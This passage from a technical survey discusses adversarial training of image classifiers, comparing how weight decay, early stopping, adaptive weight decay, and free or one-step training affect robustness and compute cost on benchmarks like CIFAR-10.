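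Random search and a method that models the results of earlier trials did about as well as the grid search. All three needed about 50 trials to come close to their best result, which is a lot of adversarial training to tune two hyperparameters.

### How weight decay changes adversarial training

λ itself turns out to be one of the most important settings in adversarial training. Pang and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with 34 layers on CIFAR-10 against L∞ attacks at 8/255 and changed only λ. Accuracies are in per cent:

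| λ | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.9 | 49.5 | 46.4 |
| 0.0002 | 86.1 | 52.1 | 48.7 |
| 0.0005 | 86.1 | 56.6 | 52.2 |

All three values were in common use. Raising λ from the lowest to the highest increased accuracy by 7 points under PGD and almost 6 under AutoAttack, while clean accuracy barely changed. Cross-sections of the decision boundary showed a wider margin at 0.0005.

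The same change matters for other forms of adversarial training, such as TRADES, which balances errors on clean images against errors on attacked ones. Raising λ from 0.0002 to 0.0005 improved TRADES's accuracy under AutoAttack by 2 to 4 points, enough to overtake the best published results of the time. Many proposed improvements to adversarial training are no larger than this, so a comparison between two methods means little if they used different values of λ.

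These results also partly support using weight decay, which clearly improves robustness when combined with adversarial training. They don't show that it can replace adversarial training or that it helps against attacks in other norms, since all the test attacks used the same norm as training.

### Robust overfitting

A network overfits when it keeps improving on its training data but gets worse on new data. Large networks suffer surprisingly little from this in ordinary training, so engineers often train for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that the same habit does serious harm in adversarial training. Accuracy on attacked test images rises briefly after the first cut in the learning rate, then declines for the rest of training, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. They called this robust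 overfitting. The figures are accuracies in per cent under L∞ PGD:

| Dataset | ε | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by half a point over the same period, so tests on clean images would not have revealed the problem. The decline was smaller, less than 3 points, for L2 training at a budget of 0.5.

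The simplest remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them during training, and kept the version of the network that did best on them. Running a 10-step attack on those images after every epoch adds only about 2% to the training computation. Early stopping also makes the second half of a long run unnecessary, because robustness on CIFAR-10 peaks shortly after epoch 100 of 200.

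They compared early stopping with other ways to prevent overfitting, each at its best setting, on a ResNet-18. Cutout hides part of each image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. Accuracies are in per cent under PGD on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 51.4 | 47.0 |
| L2 weight decay | 53.6 | 44.8 |
| Cutout | 53.3 | 51.2 |
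| Mixup | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| Extra images with machine-made labels | 59.8 | 52.9 |
| Early stopping | 53.3 | 53.1 |

Weight decay was the least effective method for a network trained to the end, 8 points behind early stopping. Preventing robust overfitting required a weight decay coefficient λ so large that the network could no longer fit the data well. The best compromise is uncertain, because Rice and colleagues give it as 0.05 in one place and 0.005 in another. Combining a tuned λ with early stopping gained only 0.3 points over early stopping alone.

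Rice and colleagues varied λ upwards from 0.0005, while the largest losses that Pang and colleagues found came from values below that. This difference could explain why the result seems to contradict the 7-point effect of λ that Pang and colleagues found. Pang and colleagues also kept the best version of each network, which is a form of early stopping, and the networks with a smaller λ still did worse. Early stopping can therefore replace extra weight decay, but not the usual amount.

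Extra data helped most, adding more than 6 points with early stopping. Without early stopping, accuracy varied widely from one epoch to the next. An ordinary classifier labelled the extra images in the table. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that robust overfitting disappears completely on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images labelled this way.

### Adaptive weight decay

A fixed λ has a different effect at different stages of training. When the gradient of the classification loss is large, the pull of weight decay is small by comparison, and when the gradient shrinks, the same pull can dominate. Ghiasi and colleagues therefore recompute λ at every update, so that the two stay in proportion. With w for the weights, η for the learning rate and κ for a constant that the engineer chooses, each update works as follows:

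1. Compute the gradient g of the classification loss with respect to w.
2. Set λ = κ · ‖g‖₂ / ‖w‖₂.
3. Smooth the result by mixing it with the previous average: λ̄ ← 0.1 · λ̄ + 0.9 · λ.
4. Update the weights: w ← w − η · (g + λ̄w).

Without the smoothing, the norm of the decay term λw would always be κ times the norm of the gradient. If κ is 0.022 and the weights have norm 10, λ is 0.0022 when the gradient has norm 1 and 0.00022 when it has norm 0.1. The method computes only two extra norms per update, so it adds almost no time.

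Ghiasi and colleagues combined it with 7-step PGD training and compared it with the best fixed λ they could find. Accuracies are in per cent under AutoAttack:

| Dataset | Best fixed λ | Accuracy | Best κ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00089 | 45.19 | 0.022 | 50.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0005 | 22.53 | 0.022 | 27.15 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.00211 | 16.73 | 0.017 | 19.74 |
| SVHN | 0.0000005 | 44.16 | 0.024 | 47.10 |
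| FashionMNIST | 0.00089 | 78.73 | 0.014 | 79.24 |
| Flowers | 0.005 | 32.35 | 0.067 | 39.22 |

The headline gains of 10% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100 are relative; each is just under 5 percentage points in absolute terms. Clean accuracy also rose on every dataset except Flowers.

The CIFAR-10 gain may be partly due to a weak baseline. Pang and colleagues reached 52.2% with a fixed λ of 0.0005, higher than either figure in the table. Their network was somewhat deeper, and they trained it on all the images with more attack steps. They also cut the learning rate sharply near the end of training, whereas Ghiasi and colleagues lowered it gradually along a cosine curve. In tests by Rice and colleagues, gradual schedules, including a cosine one, always had a lower peak accuracy than a sharp cut. Adaptive decay might partly make up for the cosine schedule.

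The tuning advantage is more convincing. Across the six datasets, the best κ varied by a factor of less than 5, while the best fixed λ varied by a factor of 10,000. An engineer who started from κ = 0.022 on a new dataset would probably need only a short search.

### Counting the cost

An ordinary training step makes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradients. Each PGD step adds one more forward and backward pass, so training with K attack steps takes K + 1 times as many passes, which is 8 times for 7-step PGD and 11 times for 10-step PGD. Attacking only a share r of each batch lowers the factor to 1 + rK. Training on two attack types roughly doubles the number of passes.

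Counting passes overstates the work a little, because an attack step needs the gradient with respect to the image but not the weights. Computing the weight gradient is about a third of the work of an ordinary training step, so skipping it during the attack can reduce the factor for 7-step PGD to about 5.7.

Galloway and colleagues were right that weight decay avoids the extra computation of PGD. Weight decay adds one multiplication per weight to each update, while a convolutional weight applied at every position of a 32 × 32 image is already used in about 131,000 multiplications in one forward pass over a batch of 128 images.

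Training one network with 7-step PGD takes the same compute as training eight ordinary networks, each with a different value of λ. Trying six values of ε takes the compute of 48 ordinary runs, and a search of 50 trials takes that of 400. The 180-network experiment proposed in the previous section would take the compute of 1,230 ordinary runs, with 30 for the networks without adversarial training and 1,200 for the other 150.

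Tuning with less compute is an advantage only if it finds a network that is robust enough. Zimmer and Karame searched over four ordinary training settings, including λ, and their best combination still did much worse than adversarial training under both L∞ attacks. For an engineer who must resist such attacks, eight ordinary training runs don't provide the same robustness as one adversarial training run.

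### Free and one-step training

Researchers have found ways to avoid most of the computation that PGD requires. "Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses one backward pass to compute the gradients for both the weights and the image. It updates the weights and the perturbation at the same time, then repeats this several times on the same batch. With four repeats, the engineer trains for a quarter as many epochs, so the total computation stays close to that of ordinary training.

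The version of one-step training that Wong, Rice and Kolter published in 2020 starts from a random point within the budget and takes a single FGSM step, so each update requires two forward and two backward passes.

Pang and colleagues trained the same Wide ResNet with all three methods at λ = 0.0005. In the table, a pass means one forward and one backward pass over the whole training set, and accuracies are in per cent:

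| Training | Epochs | Passes | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 110 | 1,210 | 86.1 | 52.2 |
| Free, 4 repeats | 24 | 96 | 88.2 | 45.7 |
| One-step | 15 | 30 | 82.9 | 44.1 |

Both fast methods took fewer passes than 110 epochs of ordinary training would. One-step training used a fortieth of PGD training's passes and reached 84% of its accuracy under AutoAttack. Part of the gap may come from the shorter training rather than the weaker attack used in training.

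With a small L2 budget, one-step training is almost as robust as multi-step training. Rice and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at an L2 budget of 0.5, and the best accuracy under PGD was 70.8% with one-step training and 71.6% with 10-step training. In Kireev and colleagues' tests, the best L2 budget for common corruptions was only 0.1, so someone who cares about corruptions but not attacks can probably use one-step training, with about twice the compute of ordinary training.

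One-step training has its own failure mode, catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD can suddenly drop to almost zero during training while accuracy under FGSM stays high. This is a form of gradient masking, because the loss surface has curved so that a single large step misses nearby adversarial examples. Training then continues on harmless examples, and the failure does not show up in the training loss.

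After catastrophic overfitting, PGD succeeds even on the training images, so an engineer can detect the collapse by occasionally running PGD on one training batch. In robust overfitting, the network still resists PGD on its training images but fails on new ones. Rice and colleagues found that a long run collapsed with the recommended step size of 10/255 but not with 7/255. Robust overfitting still occurred with the smaller step, and the network lost 6 points to it by the end of training. One-step training therefore takes much less compute per run but needs more monitoring.

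### What more compute buys

The savings can also be used to train a larger network. Rice and colleagues varied the width of a Wide ResNet and found that the best accuracy under attack kept rising with width, although robust overfitting occurred at every size. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examines the limits of robustness using a human evaluation and scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it.

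Choosing λ well can matter more than network size. Pang and colleagues also trained a Wide ResNet twice as wide as their main one, which requires about four times the computation. At λ = 0.0005, doubling the width raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 52.2% to 53.3%. At λ = 0.0001, the wider network reached 47.6%, which is 4.6 points below the narrower network at λ = 0.0005.

Those gains are against the attack used in training. *OODRobustBench* found that increasing model size helps less against unseen attacks, although in Kaufmann and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, a much larger training set was associated with better results on unseen attacks.
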